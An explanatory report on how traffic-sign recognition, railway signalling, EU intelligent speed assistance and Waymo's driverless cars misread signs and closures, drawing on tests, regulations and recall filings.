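# When automated transport and industrial systems misread ordinary signs, signals and sensors

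## How automated systems read signs and sensors, and how a reading goes wrong

Automated machines in transport and industry act on readings. Software in a car reads speed-limit signs in camera images. A track circuit, which runs through the rails, detects whether a train occupies a section of line, and a gauge in a chemical plant sends readings to the controller that opens a valve. A misreading occurs when the recorded state differs from the true state. For example, the software may record a limit of 70 where the sign shows 20, or the circuit may register an empty track under a standing train.

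The equipment ranges from neural networks, which learn from example pictures, to automatic circuits like those railways used long before cars had electronics. They belong together because each acts on a signal as though it were true. A car that has recorded no stop sign keeps going, just as a signalling system that has recorded no train on the track lets another one proceed.

### From the sign to the brake

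A car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second. Light from the sign passes through the windscreen and lens to the camera's sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. Low sun, rain or dirt on the glass can spoil the image before any software runs, and distance alone removes most of the detail. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sign 200 metres away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. Apparent width doubles each time the distance halves, so the same sign would be about 20 pixels wide at 100 metres and 40 at 50 metres.

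A detector then searches the image and draws a box around anything that resembles a sign. It can miss a real sign, particularly a small or half-hidden one, or box something that merely looks like one. Some vehicles supplement the camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Sign faces have a reflective coating that returns an unusually strong pulse, and Lazar and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm use these strong pulses as further evidence of a sign when the camera image is poor. But beyond 100 metres only a few pulses come back from a sign, and a timing error of a few milliseconds between the laser and the camera is enough to put their readings in different places.

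Next, a classifier gives the boxed candidate a name from a fixed list, such as "stop", "give way" or "limit 30". It can choose the wrong name, and it will misname any sign whose type is not on the list unless the designers have included a "none of these" option.

Tracking links the boxes from successive images, so that twenty pictures of one sign count as one sign. This is difficult because the sign's image grows faster as the car approaches. The growth rate equals the image's width times the car's speed, divided by the distance to the sign. For the car above, that is 0.7 pixels per second at 200 metres and about 11 at 50 metres. Many standard trackers assume steady motion and can lose the sign as the car gets closer. Designers choose separately how long a sign stays in force after a lorry hides it, which is known as sign memory.

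The software may also check the sign against a stored map. An outdated map can mislead the car, since it may lack a new stop sign or still show one that the council has removed. Without a map, though, the car cannot detect that a sign is missing. European train control has a formal way to detect missing trackside equipment. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from ERA, the EU's rail agency, explains that transponders on the track can be announced to the train in advance, so that a missing one counts as a fault.

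A planner then determines what the sign requires of the car. To help it, software by Lazar and colleagues labels each sign as readable, unreadable or seen from behind, estimates how much of it is hidden, and discards signs that belong to another road. The software also treats any sign more than 100 metres away as not yet relevant, which at motorway speed leaves 3.3 seconds before the car reaches the sign. A planner can assign a correctly read sign to the wrong road, or receive the reading too late. At 50 km/h, a car braking moderately at 3 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop, so a correct reading at 20 metres comes too late for a normal stop.

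Finally, the vehicle brakes or warns a person to brake. The brakes may respond poorly, and the person may be looking elsewhere or may have learned to ignore the warning.

### Four outcomes that look alike

"The car failed to recognise the sign" can describe four different events. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | On the road | In the system's record | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
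| Missed detection | A stop sign behind an overgrown hedge | No sign | Drives through the junction |
| False alarm | A red bakery sign and no stop sign | A stop sign | Brakes in moving traffic |
| Wrong class | A stop sign with faded lettering | A no-entry sign | Turns off to find another route |
| Correct reading, wrong action | A clear stop sign | A stop sign, assigned to the service road alongside | Drives through the junction |

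A car may cross a junction without stopping because a hedge partly hides the sign and the car fails to recognise it, or because the car's planner wrongly assigns the sign to the service road. These faults need different repairs, since training on more pictures of half-hidden signs would not correct the planner's error.

Reducing missed detections tends to increase false alarms. A detector reports a candidate when its score passes a threshold; if engineers lower the threshold, the detector finds more real signs but also reports more false ones. Tracking candidates across images can involve a similar trade-off. On scenes that Lazar and colleagues chose for their difficulty, their detector alone found 73% of the real signs, and 66% of its boxes matched a real sign. Two standard trackers raised the share of correct boxes to 70% and 72%, because a false box seldom persists from one image to the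 next, but they lowered the share of signs found to 68% and 69%. The team's own tracker did somewhat better than the detector on both measures, with 74% of signs found and 71% of boxes correct.

The same paper reports a headline miss ratio of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences. Its formula defines the miss ratio as the share of signs not found, so finding 74% would mean missing 26%. The difficult scenes must account for part of the gap between 0.49% and 26%, and the method of counting may account for more. A miss rate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which scenes it covers.

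Some misreadings are more dangerous than others. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, graded every possible confusion between the signs in a German test collection from 0 (no safety risk) to 2 (a possible serious accident). Their best single network identified 98.13% of about 6,300 images correctly. Of its roughly 118 errors, 17 were graded 2 and 27 were graded 1, so most posed no safety risk on this scale. The grades are a matter of judgement, however. Mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign is graded 0, which looks lenient because a car that slows down without stopping has still run the junction.

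### Learned recognition and fixed circuits

A fixed circuit follows a rule that somebody wrote down, such as opening a contact when the temperature rises above 90 degrees. Surf Wiki's online encyclopedia article *Wrong-side failure* describes a relay, an electrically operated switch, that needs current before a signal can show green. An engineer can list the ways such a device might break and work out on paper what the signal will show in each case. If the wire breaks or the battery dies, the relay opens and the green light cannot come on. If the contacts weld together, the green light may stay on when it should not.

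Designers train a neural network to recognise stop signs by giving it many labelled pictures, rather than by writing a rule. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The network's errors therefore depend on which pictures it was trained on, and engineers cannot tell from its internal numbers which photographs it will misread.

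A test by Lazar and colleagues shows how much training examples matter. They trained a detector on a public collection of driving scenes from 14 European countries, where it scored 0.55 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding signs, avoiding false boxes and placing each box accurately. On Qualcomm's own scenes, from more than 60 countries, the same detector scored 0.38. Both collections came from identical sensors, so the hardware could not explain the drop. Further training on Qualcomm's scenes raised the score to 0.65, which makes it unlikely that they were simply harder. The test does not show how well the retrained detector would work in a country outside both collections, because its test scenes came from the same source as its new training scenes.

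A network also attaches a probability to each answer, and people easily mistake that number for a measure of reliability. The network usually gives every class a raw score, then converts the scores exponentially into positive numbers that add up to one. A class that scores five points above its only serious rival gets 99.3%, whatever the image shows. These probabilities would be trustworthy if the network were well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the readings it marked 90% probable were right. Gao and colleagues caution that such scores are often not calibrated, so a high probability can accompany a wrong answer. In their tests, a 20 limit was often read as 70, an error that might make a car speed up.

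A stuck gauge can also give a false reading without any warning. The practical difference is that engineers can foresee most of the ways a gauge sticks and design the circuit to handle them.

### Ordinary causes and deliberate ones

Most of the causes so far have been ordinary: glare, dirt, wear, a sign in an unusual place, an outdated map, a broken wire. Some involve no broken part. Network Rail's *Signal Maintenance Testing Handbook* (2024), from the company that runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, has separate test guides for a colour-light signal "degraded by sunlight" and one "obscured by obstruction". The lamp may work perfectly, but the handbook classes both as dangerous failures, which is sensible because a driver who cannot make out a red light gets no protection from it. A car's camera has the same problem when the sun is behind a traffic light.

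An adversarial alteration is a change to a sign or scene that someone designs to make software misread it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey, describes how small changes to an input, sometimes too slight for a human eye to notice, can make a neural network give a wrong answer, and it lists modified traffic signs as one way to mislead a vehicle. Graffiti on a stop sign is deliberate, but it counts as an ordinary cause here unless the painter meant to mislead software. The distinction matters for estimating risk. Engineers can count how often glare occurs, but past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can search for the change that does the most damage.

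### Failing towards danger or towards safety

Railways have the oldest vocabulary for how a fault affects protection. ERA defines a wrong-side failure as "an equipment failure tending to cause danger to rail traffic". The standard example is a signal that shows green when it should be red. Network Rail's glossary describes a wrong-side failure as one where the equipment did not fail safe. A right-side failure leaves the protection in place, as when a wire breaks and the signal goes to red. ERA also separates wrong-side failures that another part of the signalling system covers from those that nothing covers, which can put two trains on the same track.

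Old wiring and modern software can both cause "wrong-side" failures, which leave a system less safe. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch gives examples of both in its *Summary of learning* (2023) and notes that the railway increasingly depends on software.

The railway terms apply only partly to roads. Missing a stop sign removes protection much as a false green signal does, even though every component may be working to specification. The terms fit false alarms less well. A track circuit that detects a train on an empty line causes a delay but usually leaves the service safe, whereas a car that brakes hard because it has misread a bakery sign puts the driver behind at risk.

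A safe state is the condition that a system falls back to when it cannot trust its readings. For a train this is normally a standstill. ERA's glossary notes that on-board equipment in the European system commands the emergency brake when it has no power. Staff must then get trains moving again by procedure and careful communication, with few engineering controls to catch a mistake. Choosing a safe state is harder on a road, because a car that stops in a fast lane or on a level crossing creates a new hazard. The industry calls the road version a "minimal risk condition", the term used in Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. The official wording is still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 draft amendment to United Nations rules that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition. UN News' *New global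 rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June.

The fallback starts only if a problem is detected. A blocked camera is fairly easy to detect. But if the software reads a 20 speed-limit sign as 70 and assigns that reading a high probability, the system can't tell the error from a correct reading without a second source of information or a separate check, such as a runtime monitor.

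### Who is responsible for the reading

On the road, that second source has traditionally been the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which differ in who is responsible for noticing a misreading. According to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the driver is fully responsible at Levels 0 to 2, while the system warns, brakes in an emergency, or helps with steering and speed. At Level 3, the system drives and the person stays available to take over. At Level 4, the system drives without that help, but only in a limited area or set of conditions. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) gives a local driverless taxi as the example. A Level 5 system would work everywhere.

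A driverless system is one at Level 4 or 5, which does the whole driving task with no human driver in charge. Level 3 fits neither that description nor the older idea of assistance. Driverless vehicles may still have a remote assistant, who answers questions about what the vehicle's sensors show. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, SAE treats this as a different job from remote driving. The assistant is of little use against a confident misreading, because nothing prompts the software to send a question.

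Driver assistance is automation that steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible. This definition is a little wider than the scheme in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which does not classify functions that only warn or inform as driving automation, because they do none of the driving. A dashboard display of the speed limit is one such function, and a wrong number on it does no harm until the driver or a linked speed control acts on it. NHTSA advises American buyers that even the highest level of automation on sale to them requires their undivided attention, so in a private car the driver is still the check on a misread sign.

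## Cars that show the wrong speed limit

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit from cameras and maps, then warns the driver or limits the car's speed. Every new car sold in the EU has had to have it since July 2024. *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* (Jervis, 2026) notes that the requirement also covers Northern Ireland but not Great Britain. Even so, almost every new car in the UK has ISA. The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* explains that most manufacturers build British cars to much the same specification as European ones.

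*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the detailed rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). It distinguishes the "applicable speed limit", which is the legal maximum for the road and type of vehicle, from the "perceived speed limit", which is the limit the system has worked out. ISA has misread the limit whenever the two differ.

### How the car arrives at one number

A satellite receiver gives the car's position, and software matches it to a road in a stored map, which gives the speed limit. A camera behind the windscreen also reads the signs. The regulation lets manufacturers choose how to combine these sources, but it describes cameras, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps together as the most reliable arrangement.

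Suppose a car's map lists a limit of 80 km/h for a country road where a road crew has put up a temporary 50 sign. Under the regulation, a real sign with a number on it takes precedence over any other information in the car, so ISA should show 50. It should do so within two seconds of passing the sign, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 44 metres. In the approval test, testers drive the car past at least three speed-limit signs that are missing from its map, so a system that only looked up stored limits would fail.

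The software keeps the last limit until a new sign, a junction or the map indicates a change. If it finds no limit, the display must make that clear. It may show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside the number.

The question mark deals with missing information, but not with signs that the camera misreads with high confidence. If the map correctly lists 110 for a motorway and the camera picks up a 50 that belongs to something else, a system that always gives signs precedence over the map will display 50. Engineers can reduce such errors by letting the map overrule an implausible sign, but applying that rule strictly would also reject the road crew's temporary 50.

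### Where the wrong number comes from

The European Commission expected errors and listed causes in the regulation's preamble: signs that are missing, in the wrong place, vandalised, manipulated or otherwise damaged; bad weather; and restrictions that are complicated, implied or different between countries. The regulation therefore calls ISA a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit.

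A car can read an exit-lane sign correctly and still show the wrong limit. A 50 sign on a motorway slip road may stand a few metres from the through lanes, in full view of the camera. Ordinary satellite positioning is only accurate to a few metres, about the width of a lane, so it cannot reliably show whether the car is leaving the motorway. The legal definition is little help, because it counts a sign as applicable if it applies to at least one lane of the car's carriageway. The dedicated sign tests avoid the problem because testers must place the signs so that the system never has several in view at once.

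Many lorries carry a round sticker on the back that shows the vehicle's own top speed, and in a single image it can look just like a road sign. *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, reports that early ISA systems read stickers on trailers, advertisements on billboards, and signs for other roads or for the entrances to private sites. It adds that the problem is gradually improving, though not in every car. A sequence of images should help, because a roadside sign grows as the car approaches, while a sticker stays about the same size if the car follows the lorry at a steady distance. This clue is much weaker when the car is catching up with the lorry, because the sticker then grows too.

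Some speed limits depend on conditions. French motorways have a limit of 130 km/h in dry weather and 110 in rain, and elsewhere the national limit may depend on the time of year, whether the car is towing a trailer, or the driver's experience. Under the regulation, ISA doesn't have to account for these conditions and may assume the most common case. A car may therefore show 130 in the rain, and the scoring formula counts that as correct.

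Some electronic signs show speed limits that change with the traffic. A stored map can't supply the current limit, so the car depends on its camera or on live data. The light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in these signs often flicker faster than the eye can see, and a short camera exposure may capture only part of the number.

Other limits are not written on any sign. In much of Europe, a town-name sign means 50 km/h, and a sign that ends one limit restores a national limit that drivers have to know. To determine the limit in these cases, ISA needs the country, the type of road and sometimes the region. Outside towns in Belgium, for instance, the usual limit is 70 km/h in Flanders and 90 km/h in Wallonia. Where regions differ, the regulation lets the manufacturer use the more common limit for the whole country, which will be wrong for some drivers. The Commission encourages governments to put up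 more signs at junctions and merging roads, where the limit can be hard for both drivers and software to determine.

The approval standard's accuracy requirements cover only signs that meet national rules on design and position, have no significant damage and have nothing covering them. They apply only when the weather leaves the signs visible and direct sunlight does not blind the camera. These conditions are sensible for a repeatable test, but passing it does not show how the system handles a faded sign behind a hedge, or one that somebody has altered to mislead the software. ISA must show a failure warning if dirt blocks the camera, but the regulation exempts temporary sun glare.

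Outdated maps are the last ordinary cause. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years of the car's life. They may charge after that, even though the system must meet the accuracy requirement for 14 years. A camera can often correct an old map at the next sign, but if the car joins the road beyond that sign, the old limit may stay on the display for several kilometres.

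### Two ways to count the errors

The EU's road test covers 400 km. Town roads, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% of the driving must be in the dark. To pass, the intelligent speed assistance system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance, so a car can show the wrong limit for up to 40 km and still pass. The system must also be correct for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

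This is distance-based accuracy: the distance driven with the correct limit on display, divided by the total distance. Event-based accuracy counts the places where the limit changes and asks at how many of them the car showed the right new limit. The two can differ a great deal. Take a 100 km route with 20 changes of limit, and a system that is wrong for 400 metres after 5 of them:

- By distance, it is wrong for 5 × 0.4 = 2 km out of 100, so it scores 98%.
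- By event, it is right at 15 changes out of 20, so it scores 75%.

Both figures are correct, but distance-based accuracy gives very little weight to the moment just after the limit changes. The display is most useful then, because a driver who has been on the same road for ten minutes probably knows the limit already.

On a 400 km route where the speed limit changes every 5 km, a system that was 400 metres late at all 80 changes would be wrong for 32 km. It would score 92% by distance, above the EU's pass mark, but 0% by the share of changes shown on time. Such a system should still fail other checks, because the dedicated sign tests allow a delay of only two seconds, and testers on the road must check that each new limit appears within a reasonable distance. But the regulation doesn't say what distance is reasonable, and the sign tests require only three signs with a number and three without.

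Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that also rates cars for insurers, has tested in-car speed limit displays on real roads. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that Thatcham's team spent more than three weeks driving three cars for a little over 4,500 miles (7,200 km), recording whether each car showed the correct limit whenever the limit changed. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham disregarded response times of up to two seconds, so the errors do not include the short delays that the regulation allows.

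| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes | Average length of an error, if limits change every 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 1.7 km |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 0.6 km |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 0.8 km |

The last column is calculated from the two scores and is not a Thatcham result. If every error begins at a change of limit, dividing the share of distance that is wrong by the share of changes missed gives the average length of an error, as a fraction of the distance between changes. For the MG, 8.7% divided by 25.7% is about a third, so the average error lasted about a third of the way to the next change. Errors that begin elsewhere, such as from a misread lorry sticker, would make the true lengths shorter. The MG missed more changes than the other two cars and, on this rough estimate, took longer to recover. The difference between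 the other two is too small to rely on.

All three cars were above 90% by distance on Thatcham's routes. Yousif Al-Ani, the engineer who leads this work at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event, which only the BMW would have reached. He also said the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and with weaker map data in the countryside. The BMW made the fewest errors, but when it was wrong it was much further from the correct limit than the Tesla, which was usually out by 10 mph. Neither percentage measures the size of the errors.

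*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that every car also displayed limits that do not exist on British public roads, with several instances each of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The low numbers may well have come from real signs in car parks and on private sites, in which case the cars read the signs correctly but applied them to the wrong road. These look like some of the easiest errors to remove, since the software could reject any number that the country does not use, as Al-Ani recommends.

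Thatcham says the three systems represent about 10% of those in new cars, which leaves most of the market untested. The press accounts give percentages but not the number of limit changes. If each car covered a third of the distance and met a new limit every 5 km, it passed about 480 changes, and gaps of eight points between cars would be unlikely to arise by chance. British roads may raise the systems' scores, because smaller signs often repeat the limit. Auto.cz points out that Czech drivers do not get this help. If the software misses the first sign but reads a repeated one, the error is shorter and the score by distance is higher, but the missed change still counts in the score by event.

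Safety ratings have not reflected these differences so far. Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their star ratings, called the speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series. Its test, according to Autocar, consisted of 60 miles on mixed roads plus track work. Euro NCAP notes that the hybrid MG combines map limits with live camera readings, so if the car Thatcham drove had the same system, using both sources did not prevent a poor score. Euro NCAP is now moving to drives of around 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

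The American approach is at an earlier stage. In June, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) issued a draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), which does not yet score accuracy. Testers drive the car along a straight, flat track past two speed-limit signs at least 500 feet (152 metres) apart, the higher limit first, and record whether the car detects and displays them. They repeat the run three times, in daylight and good weather, with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon if the car faces it. Other runs check the warnings at speeds from 5 to more than 15 mph above limits of 25 and 45 mph. The institute will decide on a rating system after a first round of testing. The draft procedure could expose a system that fails to read a plain sign, but it includes none of the awkward cases above, so it can reveal little about the kind of errors that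 Thatcham counted.

### What a wrong limit does

If the displayed limit is too low, the car warns drivers who exceed it even when they are driving legally. Under the EU rules, a car with a sound warning must first flash a symbol, within 1.5 seconds. At a constant speed, the sound follows after six seconds if the car is only just over the displayed limit, and after three if it is 30% or more over. So a driver doing 80 km/h on an 80 road, in a car that shows 50, sees the symbol flash and soon afterwards hears the sound for up to five seconds.

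A car that shows a limit of 80 in a 50 zone gives no warning to a driver doing 75, and a driver who trusts the display may speed up. Complaints about intelligent speed assistance (ISA) are a poor guide to its safety because drivers notice the errors that annoy them but not the missing warnings.

The effects are more direct when ISA controls the car's speed. The regulation allows a version that cuts engine power and, in cars and vans, may apply the brakes. The regulation caps the slowing at 3 metres per second squared, or about 11 km/h every second, and the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. Some cars also pass the displayed limit to adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Thatcham warns that an implausible limit can then cause harsh braking or acceleration, but it does not give a count of crashes.

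Despite these problems, there is fairly good evidence that ISA makes people drive more slowly. The largest trial that IIHS cites tested several types of ISA with several thousand Swedish drivers for more than a year around 2000, and every type reduced speeding violations. In a 2014 American study, frequent speeders volunteered to drive with a system that warned them at 8 mph over the limit, and they exceeded that threshold much less often than before. That margin leaves room for small errors, whereas European cars can start warning drivers when they are barely over the limit.

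Evidence on crashes is weaker. Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations* repeats a projection from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, that ISA should reduce collisions by 30%. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* rated the expected effect as strongly positive for systems that restrict speed, positive for those that assist the driver, and mixed for those that only warn. According to The Car Expert, most cars now on sale only warn, which is the type the Commission's report rated lowest.

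ISA provides none of these benefits when the driver turns it off. The regulation requires it to switch on again every time the car starts, but drivers may deactivate it, and Auto.cz describes shortcuts that need only two presses or one held button. Al-Ani says people do this because the system is inaccurate, which is plausible, but he gave no measured rate.

The nearest comparison is with other driver assistance functions. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), drawing on a European survey with almost 13,500 responses, found that 30.7% of drivers switch off lane-keeping assistance, which they rated poorly for precision, compared with 12.8% for adaptive cruise control, which they rated well. This pattern fits Al-Ani's explanation, but drivers choose to use cruise control for comfort, while ISA interrupts them.

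Better figures should exist, because the European Commission's regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA on and off, separately for sound, vibration, pedal resistance and speed control. National authorities had to send the combined data to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. Comparing those rates with each system's event-based accuracy would test Al-Ani's explanation directly.

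## Driverless cars that entered closed or flooded roads

A driver can ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard, but a driverless taxi steers and brakes according to its software's reading of a sign, with nobody at the wheel to correct it. The best-documented failures involve Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. During 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times, and one drove into a flooded road after detecting the water.

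CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. The cars had driven on California's freeways for years before they carried the public there, according to a company spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

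### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo described its cars' entries into closed roads in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a safety defect notice filed with the American regulator, NHTSA. On 11 April a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

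On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told CBS News that the car sped up near construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. He said police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it fits the recall report, which describes cars that "enter and drive at speed".

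Waymo owns the recalled cars and updated their software without taking them to a garage, starting on 16 June and finishing by 29 June. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. In the report it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo said only that the new software would perform better around construction zones. In the amended report of 2 July, it said the software recognised the zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more help from remote assistants if a car entered one.

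### A sign missed and a closure outweighed

According to the report, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. A stored map could have made this failure worse. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that these cars rely on detailed maps prepared in advance, which sudden changes to a road can contradict. If the map still listed the ramp as open and the software registered no closure sign, nothing would have prompted the car to change its route. Better sign recognition would help, as would adding planned closures to the map before the car sets off.

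For the Bay Area entries, the report states that the software wrongly put "the avoidance of other freeway hazards" first "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A car may enter a closed lane to avoid such hazards, which the report does not name. Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a lane merge, and merging traffic is a hazard that could make a car move sideways. Because the report uses "and/or", it is unclear how many of the seven cars had recognised the closure before they crossed it.

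### How a planner can see cones and still cross them

A common type of planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, scores each one and picks the path with the lowest score. The score adds together the risk of a collision, penalties for breaking traffic rules, and smaller penalties for things like hard braking. Waymo's actual scores are not public, so the numbers below are invented.

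Suppose a lorry drifts towards the car's lane, and a line of cones runs along the other side of the car, with gaps wide enough to drive through. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and hard braking carries a penalty of 5.

- If the car stays in its lane and brakes, the chance of a collision is 2%. The cost is 0.02 × 1,000 + 5 = 25.
- If it steers between the cones, the chance is 0.1%. The cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, plus a penalty for entering a closed lane.

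The planner multiplies that penalty by the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, so the car crosses the cones whenever the result is less than 24.

| Penalty for entering a closed lane | The car crosses the cones if its probability of a closure is |
|---|---|
| 15 | anything up to 100% |
| 50 | below 48% |
| 240 | below 10% |

With a penalty of 15, the car will cross even if the software puts the probability that the lane is closed at 100%. With a penalty of 50, it will cross only if that probability is low enough. A car can therefore enter a closed lane because the penalty was too low, because the software underestimated the probability of a closure, or both. Engineers can tell these causes apart if the car's log contains the probability at the moment of crossing. If it was near 100%, training the software on more pictures of cones would not have kept the car out.

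A planner that calculates collision risk from the objects its sensors have detected can also underestimate the risk of entering an empty coned-off lane. Workers and parked machinery may be a few hundred metres ahead, hidden by a bend or a lorry, and road crews put out cones partly to warn drivers about hazards they can't see yet. In that case, the 0.1% in the example is too low. A large penalty for entering the lane partly compensates for the underestimate.

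A strict ban on crossing cones would prevent the car from obeying a police officer who waved it through them, or from using the closed lane to avoid an otherwise certain crash. It would also make false alarms more dangerous, since a stray cone on the road might stop the car in moving traffic. A ranking of priorities is more flexible, since it allows the car into a closed lane only when every other path would probably end in a serious collision. Waymo's June update changed the priorities in this direction, although the recall report does not specify how far.

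Other settings also affect the result. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions a report that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive more confidently. In a planner like the one above, that could mean a larger penalty for delay, which would raise the total penalty of every cautious path. SlashGear offers no evidence that this caused the freeway entries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers cars that stopped for school buses but set off too early, also shows competing aims, since it mentions features meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

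A car in a closed lane that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop from 65 mph (105 km/h), but only about 41 metres from 35 mph (56 km/h). Slowing down as soon as a construction zone seems possible, as the June software does, therefore protects workers much better than waiting until the software has confirmed one.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

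On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive themselves, so that they would encounter fewer closed freeway lanes. Three days later three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, which draws on a Reuters report. Such a restriction depends on the company knowing where the closures are. It can list planned roadworks in advance, but it won't have listed a lane that police close after a crash in time.

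It is hard to tell whether the June software helped. The counts were similar, with 13 entries within 38 days in spring and 11 within 40 days in autumn, but driving conditions had changed. The recalled fleet had grown by about 16%, freeway service had reached another city, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, we can't calculate whether the rate per mile fell. The autumn count also starts on 1 October, so it leaves out July to September.

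*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, summarises the new recall filing. It attributes the first eight entries to cars failing to correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. This suggests a problem with the cars' recognition more than with their priorities, though a newspaper summary could easily lose that distinction.

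On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating without drivers on any freeway in the state. The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where construction workers and equipment were present. According to CBS News, the department complained that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May.

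The ban will stay in place until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter notes that the department has given no timetable. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in the other states, where California's order does not apply. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests its cars on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

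On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed that recall, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The company told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex conditions. Filing a recall is the normal procedure for a known defect, but the freeway recall was the second in about five months for much the same behaviour.

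### When police give the signal

In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes of a freeway with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them and leave an empty stretch ahead. There are usually no signs or cones, so drivers have to understand the signal from how the police are driving.

On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

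The footage cannot show what the software recorded, but the situation is difficult because a sign classifier does not cover weaving patrol cars. The software has to combine several clues, including the flashing lights, the patrol car's movement across lanes and the other drivers holding back. If it treats the patrol car as just a slow vehicle, it will normally overtake. Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can happen far from any roadworks.

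The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Tiền Phong describes the collision behind it, which Boursorama dates to 8 May. A Waymo car correctly stopped at a junction on an officer's command. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

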